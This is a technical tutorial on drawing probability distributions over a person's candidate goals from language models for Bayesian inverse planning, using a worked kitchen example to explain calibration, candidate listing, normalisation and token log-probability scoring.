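# Eliciting probability distributions over candidate goals from language models

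## What a goal prior is and what a language model can supply

A goal prior is a set of probabilities, one for each goal a person might have, assigned before considering the person's behaviour. Cognitive scientists use goal priors in models of how people interpret one another's actions, and engineers build them into robots and software assistants that must infer what a user wants. Modellers have often written these priors by hand. Large language models offer another source because they learn to predict what comes next in large bodies of text, which describe many people acting for many different reasons.

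The quality of such a prior is hard to judge directly because few studies compare a language model's goal probabilities with what people turned out to want. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as question answering, opinion surveys and forecasting, and applies to goals only by analogy.

### Bayes' rule for goals

The usual framework is Bayesian inverse planning. Planning runs from a goal to actions, and inverse planning runs from observed actions back to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wrote the rule as:

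P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". One multiplies the two factors on the right for every candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to one. These results are the posterior, the probability of each goal given the observed actions.

The likelihood, P(actions | goal, environment), comes from a model of approximately rational action. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes an observer who imagines the agent's planning, so that an action is more likely under a goal the better it serves that goal. Baker and colleagues made the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where value is the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal by way of that action. At high β the agent nearly always takes the shortest route, and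 it wanders more as β falls.

The factor P(goal | environment) is the goal prior. It can depend on any information, such as the time of day, the room and the objects within reach, except the behaviour that the likelihood will explain.

Take a case with invented numbers. Maya enters the kitchen at 7 a.m. and fills the kettle.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of filling the kettle | Product | Posterior |
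|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Make tea | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Feed the cat | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Something else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The kettle is evidence for tea over coffee, but coffee remains more probable because its prior was higher. If the likelihoods stay the same and the prior changes to 0.97 for coffee and 0.01 for each of the others, the posterior on coffee becomes 0.98 and tea drops below 0.02. Nothing about Maya has changed, so the change in the posterior comes entirely from the badly elicited prior.

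More evidence can correct a lopsided prior, but slowly. Suppose Maya next reaches for the tea tin, which is 35 times as likely if her goal is tea as if it is coffee. With the original prior, tea now leads by about 21 to 1, but with the lopsided prior, coffee still leads by nearly 2 to 1. If the prior had given tea a probability of zero, nothing Maya did could have raised it.

Another easy mistake is to treat a language model's answer as a prior when the prompt already mentions the kettle. That answer is closer to a posterior than to a prior, so multiplying it by the likelihood counts the kettle twice. In the example, applying the rule again to the posterior raises the probability of tea from 0.36 to 0.47 without any new evidence.

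Published systems set the goal prior in quite different ways. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which a player heads for one of several trophies. It makes each trophy's prior probability proportional to one over the number of steps in the shortest plan to reach it, and uses the language model only to translate the written scenario into code. In one scenario, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of the player, Alice, the silver is 3 steps south and the bronze is 5 steps south, so their prior probabilities are roughly 0.48, 0.32 and 0.19. Alice then walks 4 steps south, past the silver trophy. The likelihood of these moves outweighs the prior and makes bronze the most probable goal, which is also what human participants concluded.

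In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) had observers guess which English word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. They fitted the prior to word frequencies, which is sensible when the goal is a word. They also chose the model's settings to match human guesses, so the prior describes what observers expect, which may differ from how often players actually have each goal.

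Priors can differ in what they assume about goals as well as in the probabilities they assign. Baker and colleagues compared three priors, one in which an agent keeps a single goal, one in which the goal can change along the way, and one that allows subgoals. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched animated agents move through simple mazes and rated how likely each of three marked destinations was to be the agent's goal. The prior with changing goals matched the ratings best. Someone who writes down four goals for Maya has therefore already assumed that she has one of them and keeps it while the kettle fills.

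A language model can also supply the likelihood. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the model generates plausible actions for each candidate goal, and the system compares them with what the human did. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) includes a baseline that scores possible next actions by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is under the model, and treats actions with lower perplexity as more likely. Neither method determines the prior, which matters most when behaviour is least informative. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that saw one block-stacking action, which fitted many goals, and gave every goal the same likelihood. When the likelihoods are equal, the posterior equals the prior, so reporting all goals as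 equally probable assumes a flat prior, explicitly or implicitly.

### Tokens, probabilities and the three readouts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the output is this whole distribution. Picking one token from it is a separate step.

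A toy model with a three-token vocabulary might continue the text "At 7 a.m. Maya went into the kitchen to make" with logits of 2 for "coffee", 1 for "tea" and 0 for "toast". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Temperature divides the logits before softmax. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same. The probability of "coffee" rises to 0.87 at 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at 2, and as the temperature approaches zero the model produces "coffee" every time. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens before sampling, so a rare goal may never appear. Commercial models usually default to temperature 1, according to Aboulalaâ, and several frontier models now reject any other setting.

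The probability of a longer string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Such products quickly become tiny, so people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. If "feed", "the" and "cat" have probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 in turn, the string has probability 0.03, and its log-probability is −2.30 − 0.51 − 0.69, or about −3.51.

A base model is trained only to predict text, and this training rewards it for closely matching its probabilities to the continuations in the training text. A post-trained model has also had instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests, and usually preference fine-tuning, which shifts probability towards answers that human or automated judges rate highly and often makes the model somewhat less calibrated. The chat assistants that most people use are post-trained.

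There are three ways of getting numbers for Maya's goals out of such a model, called readouts here:

- Token log-probabilities: one gives the model a description of each goal, such as "make tea", and reads off the score of the string.
- Stated probabilities: one asks how likely each goal is, and the model writes a number in its answer. The research literature calls these numbers verbalized.
- Sampling frequencies: one asks what Maya wants many times over, independently, and counts the share of answers that name each goal, using a collapsing map, a rule that assigns every answer string to exactly one goal.

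The three estimates can disagree. A model might give coffee a probability of 0.67 by token probabilities, write "50%" when asked, and name coffee in 93 answers out of 100 (again, invented numbers). Choosing between them requires measuring which is closest to the truth.

### Calibration, scores and distance

A predictor is calibrated if a share p of the predictions it makes with confidence p turn out correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always answers with confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, if a goal prior is calibrated, then over many mornings when it gives coffee a probability of 0.5, the person should want coffee on about half of them.

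Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, we group predictions with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a system names one goal on each of 100 mornings. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it is right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.5 and it is right 55% of the time, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

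ECE has weaknesses that matter for priors. It changes with the choice of groups, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a system can push it towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. In a town where half the people want coffee, a prior that gave coffee 0.5 in every kitchen could have a perfect ECE even though it ignored whether the kitchen had a coffee machine. ECE also uses only one confidence per prediction, usually the one for the top answer, so it can miss errors in how the prior divides the remaining probability between tea and the cat.

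The log score, in the form where lower is better, is the negative logarithm of the probability the prior gave to what turned out true. If Maya wanted tea, the original prior scores −ln 0.2 = 1.61 and the lopsided one −ln 0.01 = 4.61. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability of an event and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If Maya wanted tea, the two priors score 0.64 and 0.98 on that event. With several goals, one can add up the squared differences for all of them.

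Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. On a morning when Maya wants coffee, the lopsided prior has the better log score, 0.03 against 0.69. But if the true probabilities of her goals are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the original prior averages 1.22 and the lopsided one 2.32. One correct guess is therefore weak evidence that a prior is good, and evaluating a prior takes many cases.

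Total variation (TV) distance compares two distributions without needing an individual outcome. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they do not overlap. Maya's two priors differ by 0.47, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.09, so their TV distance is 0.47. TV distance is useful when a survey gives the actual shares, or for measuring how much two readouts of one model differ.

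### How often people write it, how often they want it, how sure the model is

Three quantities can all look like the probability of a goal: how often people write about it, how often people have it, and how confident the model is that a given answer is correct. A goal prior should represent how often people have the goal, which no readout from the model measures directly.

Text is a poor record of how often people do things. In 2013 Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, challenged the assumption that people write about actions as often as the actions happen, and named the mismatch reporting bias. In a standard example from their work, repeated in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022), news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common. *Event knowledge in large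 language models* (2022) explains that people leave out what everyone already knows and discuss the unusual at length. They rarely write about feeding the cat at 7 a.m., for example. As a result, text underrepresents likely events and overrepresents unlikely ones.

A language model does more than count mentions, and it may correct part of this reporting bias. Shwartz and Choi (2020) found that the pretrained models of the time estimated common but unspoken actions better than raw text would suggest, but overestimated very rare ones and so amplified the bias in their training text. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, on the typical colours of objects. The results suggest that very large models can overcome some reporting biases that come from words appearing near each other. That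 is encouraging, but the colour of grass has one typical answer. The results don't establish whether scale also corrects the estimated *proportions* of people who go into a kitchen for coffee, tea or the cat, and none of these studies tested goals.

A model's confidence in an answer is even easier to mistake for a prior. On Maya's numbers, the correct answer to "What do people in a kitchen at 7 a.m. most often want?" is coffee, and a good model should assign that answer a confidence near 1. A confidence of 0.97 would be reasonable, but using it as the prior probability of coffee would produce the same lopsided prior that outweighed the evidence above. A model could also assign near-certainty to the claim that exactly half of such people want coffee.

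Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the case itself. They warn that standard calibration metrics treat the two alike. When the system knows nothing more about a person, variation between people is mostly aleatoric, and a goal prior should preserve it no matter how much text the model was trained on. Calibrated confidence matches goal frequency when the model is asked what a particular person wants on a particular morning and its answer is graded against what that person turned out to want. Most question-answering studies instead grade against a fixed correct answer, so good calibration in them is weak evidence of a good goal prior.

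A related problem is that, as Aboulalaâ warns, a token probability of 0.7 is an estimated token frequency, not a degree of belief in a proposition. A high probability for "coffee" after some opening phrase means that "coffee" often follows such phrases in text. Inferring what people in kitchens want from this requires a further argument.

### What makes a prior usable

A goal prior is worth putting into Bayes' rule if it meets five conditions, and a model can meet some while failing others.

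- It covers the true goal. Earlier versions of the block-spelling task handed the observer 5 to 20 possible words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 candidates. A "something else" entry holds some probability back for forgotten goals, though it cannot tell an assistant what to fetch.

- It sums to one over goals that exclude each other. A constant factor does no harm, because the posterior divides by the total anyway. Overlap does: a list with both "make tea" and "have a hot drink" counts some of Maya's mornings twice.

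- It keeps base rates, the shares that goals really have among people in that situation. The nearest evidence comes from forecasts about people. *OptimismBench* (2026) measured how far models lean towards good or bad outcomes, and on questions about health habits, such as whether a person will keep up an exercise routine, GPT-5.4-mini leaned 19.9 points towards optimism and Claude Sonnet 10.2 points towards pessimism. Two models 30 points apart cannot both have the base rate right.

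- It survives rewording. The same goals in the same situation should get the same probabilities when someone rephrases the question. In the same benchmark, the optimistic lean of Gemini Flash went from 5.1 points in English to 7.5 in Chinese. That is a modest shift for a forecast. For a goal whose true share is 2%, an error of that size would be more than the whole share.

- It is calibrated over many people and situations, and on the goals themselves. Checking this takes records of what people wanted, which are harder to come by than answer keys, and a rare goal needs a lot of them: at a true share of 2%, a hundred mornings contain about two cases.

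## Listing the candidate goals and making their scores sum to one

### What to ask the model

A goal prior is specific to a person, place and time, so the question to the model has to state all three. For Maya it might read: "Maya lives alone with a cat. At 7 a.m. on a weekday she walks into her kitchen. What does she want to do there?" If the question leaves out the cat, the model has to allow for homes without one, and feeding a cat becomes less likely. If it leaves out the hour, the model has to divide probability between breakfast and dinner.

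More detail about the person can also make the prior worse. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) warn in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* that a language model may propose biased or stereotyped hypotheses about people. Adding Maya's age or nationality improves the prior only if the model's associations with them are accurate.

The prompt should describe the world up to a chosen starting moment and leave out what Maya does next. The likelihood accounts for everything after that moment, as in Ying and colleagues' trophy game. Walking into the kitchen is also behaviour, but the prompt can include it as long as the likelihood excludes it.

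If the prompt mentions the kettle, the model's answer already includes the factor P(kettle | goal), and multiplying by the likelihood squares that factor. The error is small with one weak clue but grows quickly with more or stronger clues. Counting the kettle and the tea tin once puts the odds of tea against coffee at 21 to 1, as before, while counting them twice raises the odds to about 1,100 to 1.

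The description of the scene can also inadvertently reveal actions. "The kettle is heating on the stove" gives the model nearly as much information as "Maya put the kettle on".

Gelpí and colleagues built a system that keeps the two factors separate. The language model first generates hypotheses about a person's preferences. It then estimates how likely the available actions are under each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule combines these estimates with the prior. In one test, an agent walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and turns back to a Chinese one, passing up a Mexican one. The sensible conclusion is that the agent likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. Starting from equal priors on 20 hypotheses, the system gave this ranking a posterior of 48.4%. Prompting the same model, GPT-4o, for the posterior directly from the actions gave the ranking 1.2%.

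In a second test, an invented office worker, Alice, chose four meals, but illness or limited availability dictated three of the choices. The system wrote its 20 hypotheses from a description of her workplace before she chose anything. It ultimately assigned 37% probability to her real tastes, Thai and Indian food, while the direct method assigned 5% to those and 62% to plain or comfort food. Both tests measure the whole inference and use a model that is now old, so they are only indirect evidence about priors. But they suggest that a model shown the actions may draw the obvious conclusion without considering others.

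### Rules for the list

Once the question is fixed, the system needs a list of goals to spread the probability over. The entries should exclude one another, but they can easily overlap, as some of the 20 hypotheses GPT-4o wrote for the restaurant test do. One was that the agent chooses at random, another that it picks Chinese or Japanese depending on its plans after lunch, and another that it isn't picky and will probably take the most convenient option, Chinese. One easy-going diner could fit all three. Equal priors therefore favor a goal that is spread across several entries. Each entry starts at 5%, so this sort of diner starts at 15%, while the ranking with Japanese first starts at 5%.

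Sometimes goals are compatible, as when Maya wants coffee and also wants to feed the cat. One solution is to define the goal more narrowly, for instance as the first thing she will finish. Another is to make each entry a set of goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses sets because of how people talk to assistants. In its example, a shopper asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, then adds that it must contain no dairy. The shopper wants all of these at once. The number of possible sets doubles with each compatible goal, so three goals make eight sets and ten make 1,024.

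The entries should also have the same level of detail, or they will overlap, as "make tea" and "have a hot drink" do. The right level depends on what the system will do with the answer. A robot that only needs to fetch a mug can use "have a hot drink", but one that has to open a tin needs a more specific goal, such as "make tea".

Each goal gets one entry, however many ways there are to phrase it, and "something else" gets an entry of its own.

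### Turning answers into goals

When asked an open question, a model may word its answer differently from the list, such as "brew a cuppa", "she's after some tea" or "tea, probably". The collapsing map assigns each of these strings to one goal on the list.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the formal version. Their map B takes a prompt x and an answer z and returns one of K classes. The probability of class k is the total probability of all the answers that B sends there:

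P(k | x) = sum of P(z | x) over every answer z with B(x, z) = k

The prompt matters because the same words can mean different things in different settings. For example, "the usual" may be coffee in one kitchen and toast in another. In their question-answering experiments, a second language model maps each long answer to a short standard one, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both become "Paris". They also point out that a model may be calibrated under one map and not under another. For Maya, a model could give hot drinks the right total probability but divide it wrongly between coffee and tea.

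The hard cases are answers that fit two goals or none. Take 100 invented answers about Maya, with coffee, tea and the cat on the list:

| Answer | Count | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 50 | Coffee |
| Tea | 20 | Tea |
| Feed the cat | 10 | Feed the cat |
| Coffee, then feed the cat | 5 | Coffee, if the goal is the first thing she finishes |
| A hot drink | 7 | Ask again, or split between coffee and tea |
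| Take her tablets | 4 | Something else |
| It depends on the person | 4 | Leave out and report |

"Coffee, then feed the cat" is easy to classify once the list defines what counts as a goal. "A hot drink" is vague, and the best remedy is to ask the model which drink. If that isn't possible, one can divide the seven vague answers in the same ratio of coffee to tea as the specific ones, 50 to 20, which gives five to coffee and two to tea. This departs from a strict map and assumes that the vague answers split the same way as the specific ones.

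The four "It depends on the person" answers contain no goal, and counting them as "something else" would treat the model's reluctance to answer as a claim about Maya. Excluding them leaves counts of 60, 22, 10 and 4 out of 96, so "something else" gets about 0.04 instead of 0.08. It helps to settle such rules before looking at the totals and, if another model assigns the answers to goals, to check a sample by hand.

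### Where the candidates come from

A person can list the candidate goals for a kitchen, but the system has to propose them itself for an assistant that may receive any request.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for inferring beliefs and goals from stories and videos. The system prompts a language model to list a small number of hypotheses that fit the known facts, including what the person did. In the prompt, goals need not be very specific, and the examples are helping others, hindering them and being indifferent. A hypothesis reduction step then discards unlikely candidates, such as a belief that would make the person's action improbable. This step mainly saves money, since without it the system used 53% more tokens and was about as accurate (80.2% without the step, 80.9% with it).

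AutoToM shows the model the actions while it proposes goals. This would cause the double counting described above if the order or frequency of the proposals also set the prior, but it is harmless if the proposals only decide which goals are listed. AutoToM's equations include a separate factor P(goal), but the published prompts for estimating probabilities cover only observations, beliefs, actions and utterances, not the prior probability of a goal. Zhang and colleagues also report that the model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, and that its likelihood estimates can be wrong when several hypotheses are similar. Their benchmarks mostly supply the possible answers, so the high scores are little evidence of whether the system would propose the right goal unaided.

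The list of candidate goals has to change during a conversation. Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD ("goals from open-ended dialogue"), updates the list after each exchange. A language model proposes new sets of goals or refines old ones, removes those that have become unlikely or that the agent has already achieved, and ranks the rest. The agent acts on the sets that rank high enough and can ask the user about the others.

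Ma and colleagues also ran a small experiment that separates having the right candidate from ranking it well. They took 30 multiple-choice questions and wrote four rephrasings of each of the five options, giving 20 candidates that always included the right answer. Ranking by pairwise comparison found the right answer every time, while asking the model for the most likely candidate, or for a whole distribution, succeeded 56 to 63% of the time. When a model instead generated ten candidates from the question alone, with no guarantee that the right answer was among them, every method fell to between 27 and 37%, including simply asking the model for the answer. Thirty questions with fixed answers are very different from people's goals, but the drop was large and better ranking did not prevent it, so improving the list of candidates may well help more than improving their scores.

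People seem to generate candidates from what they have just seen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that someone who sees a friend boil a kettle will quickly think of adding tea, because the two steps so often go together. In their block-spelling game, the equivalent is completing a partial word. A simple statistical model of letter sequences proposes words that contain the letters in the tower the player has just built. These guesses need to be checked against the player's other moves. If the player puts "i" on top of "nk", "pink" comes to mind, but if the player then stacks "t" on top of "p", "pink" makes little sense, since the player would have to undo that move. The letters "ink" still fit "pink", so only reasoning about the player's plan can rule it out.

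A crude proposer, which completed a randomly chosen tower, gave the true word an average probability of about 0.07. The full system, which weighted the same kind of guesses by how well each word explained the moves, raised this to between 0.12 and 0.16. It also matched human participants' guesses slightly better than either the proposer alone or an exact calculation over every possible word. The proposer in these experiments was not a large language model, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to use one as a source of the same kind of knowledge about which steps go together.

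### Drawing goals and then weighting them

When a model generates candidate goals by sampling, goals to which it assigns higher probability already come up more often. Weighting the samples by the same model's probabilities therefore counts those probabilities twice.

Suppose a system draws 1,000 goals for Maya from a model that gives coffee 0.5, tea 0.2, the cat 0.2 and everything else 0.1. About 500 of the draws are coffee. If the system then weights each draw by the model's probability for its goal, coffee totals 500 × 0.5 = 250, tea and the cat 200 × 0.2 = 40 each, and everything else 100 × 0.1 = 10. Dividing these totals by their sum gives 0.74, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.03. This procedure squares the model's probabilities before normalizing them, though only roughly in practice, because the sampling settings and the scoring prompt seldom match exactly. Coffee was two and a half times as likely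 as tea and is now more than six times as likely.

The standard cure is importance weighting, which divides each draw's weight by the probability of proposing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give each proposed word the weight

P(word, actions) / Q(word | current state, latest action)

where P combines the prior with how well the word explains the moves, and Q is the proposer's probability for the word. The division matters a good deal here because they fitted the prior and the proposer to the same word frequencies. It also makes it safe for the proposer to look at the actions, since dividing by Q removes whatever influence they had on the draw.

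If the draws come from the prior, the prior and the proposal probability cancel, leaving the likelihood as the only weight. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) describes this cancellation in a system that draws statistical models, rather than goals, from a language model. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) applies the same idea to goals. It samples them from a goal prior, gives each a starting weight of one, and changes the weights only as observations arrive. Sampling from the prior also avoids having to calculate the prior probability of any particular goal. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) relies on this to work with commercial models that don't expose token probabilities, sampling hypotheses from the model without scoring them.

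When candidates are sampled from anything other than the prior, weighting them correctly requires dividing by the probability of proposing each one, which the system can't do if those probabilities are hidden. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) faced this problem with GPT-4. It removes duplicate samples and weights each distinct hypothesis by prior times likelihood, so how often a hypothesis is proposed affects only whether it makes the list. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) omits the full importance weights for the same reason and uses only likelihood scores. Unless something else corrects for it, the proposal distribution then acts as an unintended prior.

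How to treat repeated goals depends on whether their weights have been divided by Q. If they have, one adds the weights of identical goals, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do. If they haven't, one keeps a single copy, because adding undivided weights brings back the squaring.

The prior can also come from a source other than the proposer. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), a language model suggests hypotheses about what makes a machine switch on, and a separate prior favours the shorter or simpler ones. Such a prior is reasonable for guessing a rule but would be a poor choice for goals, since the extra word in "feed the cat" doesn't make it less common than "make tea".

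### Dividing by the total

With a list and a score for each entry, normalisation is one line:

p(g) = s(g) / (sum of s over all the goals on the list)

Suppose someone asks a model separately how likely Maya is to have each of four goals. It answers 0.7 for coffee, 0.5 for tea, 0.3 for feeding the cat and 0.2 for making toast. These add up to 1.7, but the probabilities of goals that exclude each other can't total more than 1. Dividing each answer by 1.7 gives 0.41, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.12, which sum to 1.

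These numbers are a correct prior only if the list is complete and every original score was too high or too low by the same factor. If each score is c times the true probability, the scores sum to c, and dividing by c gives the true probabilities. If the factor differs between goals, dividing by the sum doesn't remove those differences. The model might instead inflate every answer by a fixed amount. An excess of 0.175 on each answer would also explain the total of 1.7, and subtracting it leaves 0.525, 0.325, 0.125 and 0.025. Toast gets 0.12 if we divide and 0.025 if we subtract, and we can't tell from the four answers which is closer to the truth. Coherence tests can show that scores are inconsistent, but choosing a correction requires data on what people wanted.

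The probabilities may also be correct, and the question may be wrong to assume that Maya has only one goal. If she often wants to make coffee and feed the cat on the same morning, probabilities that sum to 1.7 mean that she has an average of 1.7 of these goals each morning. Dividing by the total would then understate the probability of every goal.

Duplicates distort the probabilities more visibly. Adding "brew a cup of tea" to the list with a score of 0.5, the same as "make tea", raises the total to 2.2. Coffee's probability falls to 0.32, and the two tea entries together hold 0.45. Tea now leads, although no one has learned anything about Maya. Deleting the extra entry fixes this, because each of the two scores already applied to tea as a whole. With token probabilities, each wording holds only part of the goal's probability, so the fix is to sum over paraphrases instead.

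Dividing by the proposal probability does not remove this kind of distortion. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* notes the objection that a model may express some hypotheses in many forms and so give them extra probability. The sampling procedure still reproduces the model's prior correctly, but this does not establish that the prior is a desirable one.

Some scores should not go into the formula. In its probabilistic version, GOOD asks a model which of two goal sets is more likely, then adds two to the winner's wins and two to the loser's losses. After adding one to each tally, it scores a set by its wins divided by its wins plus losses. If coffee beats tea and the cat, and tea beats the cat, the scores are 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. They add up to 1.5, and with 20 candidates and every pair compared they would add up to 10. Dividing by the total would make them sum to one,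 but the result would mean little. Coffee wins the comparison whether it is slightly more likely than tea or a hundred times more likely, so the tally records the order of the goals but not how much more likely one is than another. An order may be enough for Ma and colleagues, who set a threshold on the scores to decide which goals are safe to act on, but Bayes' rule also requires the relative likelihoods.

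### How much to leave for "something else"

Leaving goals off the list doesn't change the ratios between the listed goals. If coffee is 1.4 times as likely as tea, it remains so whichever other goals are missing. But the listed goals' probabilities are too high, because they are made to sum to one without the missing goals. This matters most when the person does something that none of the listed goals explains.

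Suppose the system reserves 0.10 for "something else" and shares the other 0.90 in the proportions above, giving coffee 0.37, tea 0.26, the cat 0.16 and toast 0.11. If Maya then opens the drawer where she keeps her tablets, and this action has a likelihood of 0.01 under each listed goal and 0.1 under "something else", the posterior on "something else" rises to 0.53. Without that entry, the likelihoods are all equal, so the action leaves the distribution unchanged, with coffee still at 0.41. The update requires a separate likelihood for "something else". Because that entry stands for many different goals, its likelihood should be spread widely over the possible actions.

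There are three ways of choosing the reserved amount. The easiest is to show the model the list and ask how likely it is that the person wants something not on it. The answer can vary with the situation, and be higher for a hotel lobby than for a coffee queue. But it comes from the same model whose other estimates are in doubt, so it may be unreliable too. It helps to set this amount first and divide the remainder among the listed goals, as in the example, because if "something else" is scored alongside them, its share shrinks whenever the other scores are inflated.

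A second way is to ask the open question many times, without showing the list, and take the share of answers that the collapsing map doesn't match to any goal on it. In the table of Maya's answers this was 4 out of 96. The answers must come from a new batch, because those used to build the list all match it by construction and would give a share of zero. The method finds only goals that the model would mention, so it probably misses the dull ones that people rarely write about. Some smoothing is also necessary, because a count of zero doesn't justify a probability of zero. If 3% of all answers were off the list, a batch of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty.

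The third way is to set the reserve from records of how often the list failed to include what people turned out to want. If that happened on 14 of the last 200 mornings, the reserve should be about 0.07. This is the only one of the three ways that measures people rather than the model, and it is preferable where the records exist and the setting has not changed much. The estimate goes out of date whenever the list changes. A new assistant has no records, so it has to begin with the unmatched share, perhaps raised a little, and replace it with the observed rate as records accumulate.

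When "something else" becomes the leading explanation, the system should propose new goals and take their probability from that reserve. If "take her tablets" joins Maya's list with a prior of 0.03, "something else" drops from 0.10 to 0.07 and coffee stays at 0.37. The question used to elicit the 0.03 must not mention the drawer. The system then has to evaluate the new goal against everything Maya has done since she walked in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do this for late proposals by simulating a plan for the new goal from the first move.

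## Scoring goal descriptions with token log-probabilities

The most direct way to score each listed goal is to use the model's token probabilities. One can score each goal's description as a continuation of the prompt, label the goals with letters and score the letters, or score a word such as "plausible" or "yes" after each goal. Each format poses a slightly different question and distorts the prior differently. The probabilities for Maya below are invented.

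### Scoring the whole description

The prompt describes the situation and stops just before the goal: "At 7 a.m. on a weekday Maya walks into her kitchen. She wants to". Each goal on the list then completes the sentence. If x is the prompt and goal g consists of k tokens, t₁ to tₖ, the chain rule gives the score:

log P(g | x) = log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(tₖ | x, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Converting the scores back to probabilities and dividing by their total gives the prior.

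| Continuation | Token probabilities | Product | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| make coffee | 0.20 × 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.56 |
| make tea | 0.20 × 0.12 | 0.024 | 0.22 |
| feed the cat | 0.06 × 0.50 × 0.80 | 0.024 | 0.22 |

Suppose the list has "feed the cat its breakfast" instead, and the two extra words have probabilities 0.02 and 0.50. The product falls to 0.00024 and the goal's share of the prior drops from 0.22 to 0.003, although the goal has hardly changed. Each extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than one, so longer descriptions tend to score lower. Part of the problem is surface-form competition, in which different wordings of the same goal split its probability. There are many ways to describe feeding the cat, and this one gets very little of the total.

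Ren, Dixit and colleagues (*Robots That Ask For Help*, 2023) ran into this problem when they built KnowNo, a system that lets a robot decide when to ask a person what an instruction means. They call the probability of a whole string a "rather poor scoring function" for steps written in ordinary language, and it performed poorly when they tried it.

A common fix is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, but this can overcorrect. Exponentiating the averages gives 0.24 for coffee, 0.15 for tea and 0.29 for the cat, which normalise to 0.36 for coffee and 0.42 for the cat. "Feed the cat" scores highest because "the" and "cat" are easy to predict after "feed", which is weak evidence of how often anyone wants to do it.

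The averaged score is also no longer a probability. Averaging amounts to raising each string's probability to the power 1/k, which varies with length. Averaging changes the odds even between two goals of the same length. Coffee was 2.5 times as likely as tea before averaging but only 1.6 times as likely after, and this distortion carries into the posterior. It is safer to start by writing all the goals at a similar length and in the same grammatical form, though this only reduces the problem.

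The chain rule gives the probability that an answer begins with a goal's text. The probability of "feed the cat" therefore includes the probability of every longer answer that starts the same way, such as "feed the cat its breakfast", and the two overlap if both are on the list. Scoring a full stop after each goal makes the strings mutually exclusive, but it adds a token whose probability varies from goal to goal.

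Spacing also affects the scores. Most tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it, so " coffee" with its space is one token and "coffee" without it is another. If the prompt ends in a space, the model has to continue with the second kind, which rarely follows a space in its training data. The probability of coffee might fall from 0.30 to 0.04 and that of tea from 0.12 to 0.03, which would reduce the ratio between them from 2.5 to 1.3. The prompt should therefore end without a space, and each goal should begin with one. Tokenising the prompt and the goal together is a useful way to check that the boundary between them falls where expected.

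A tokeniser may also keep one word whole and split another into pieces, and the same string can usually be split in several ways. The string's full probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits, but people normally score only the standard one. The probability left out is usually small for common words and harder to predict for unusual names.

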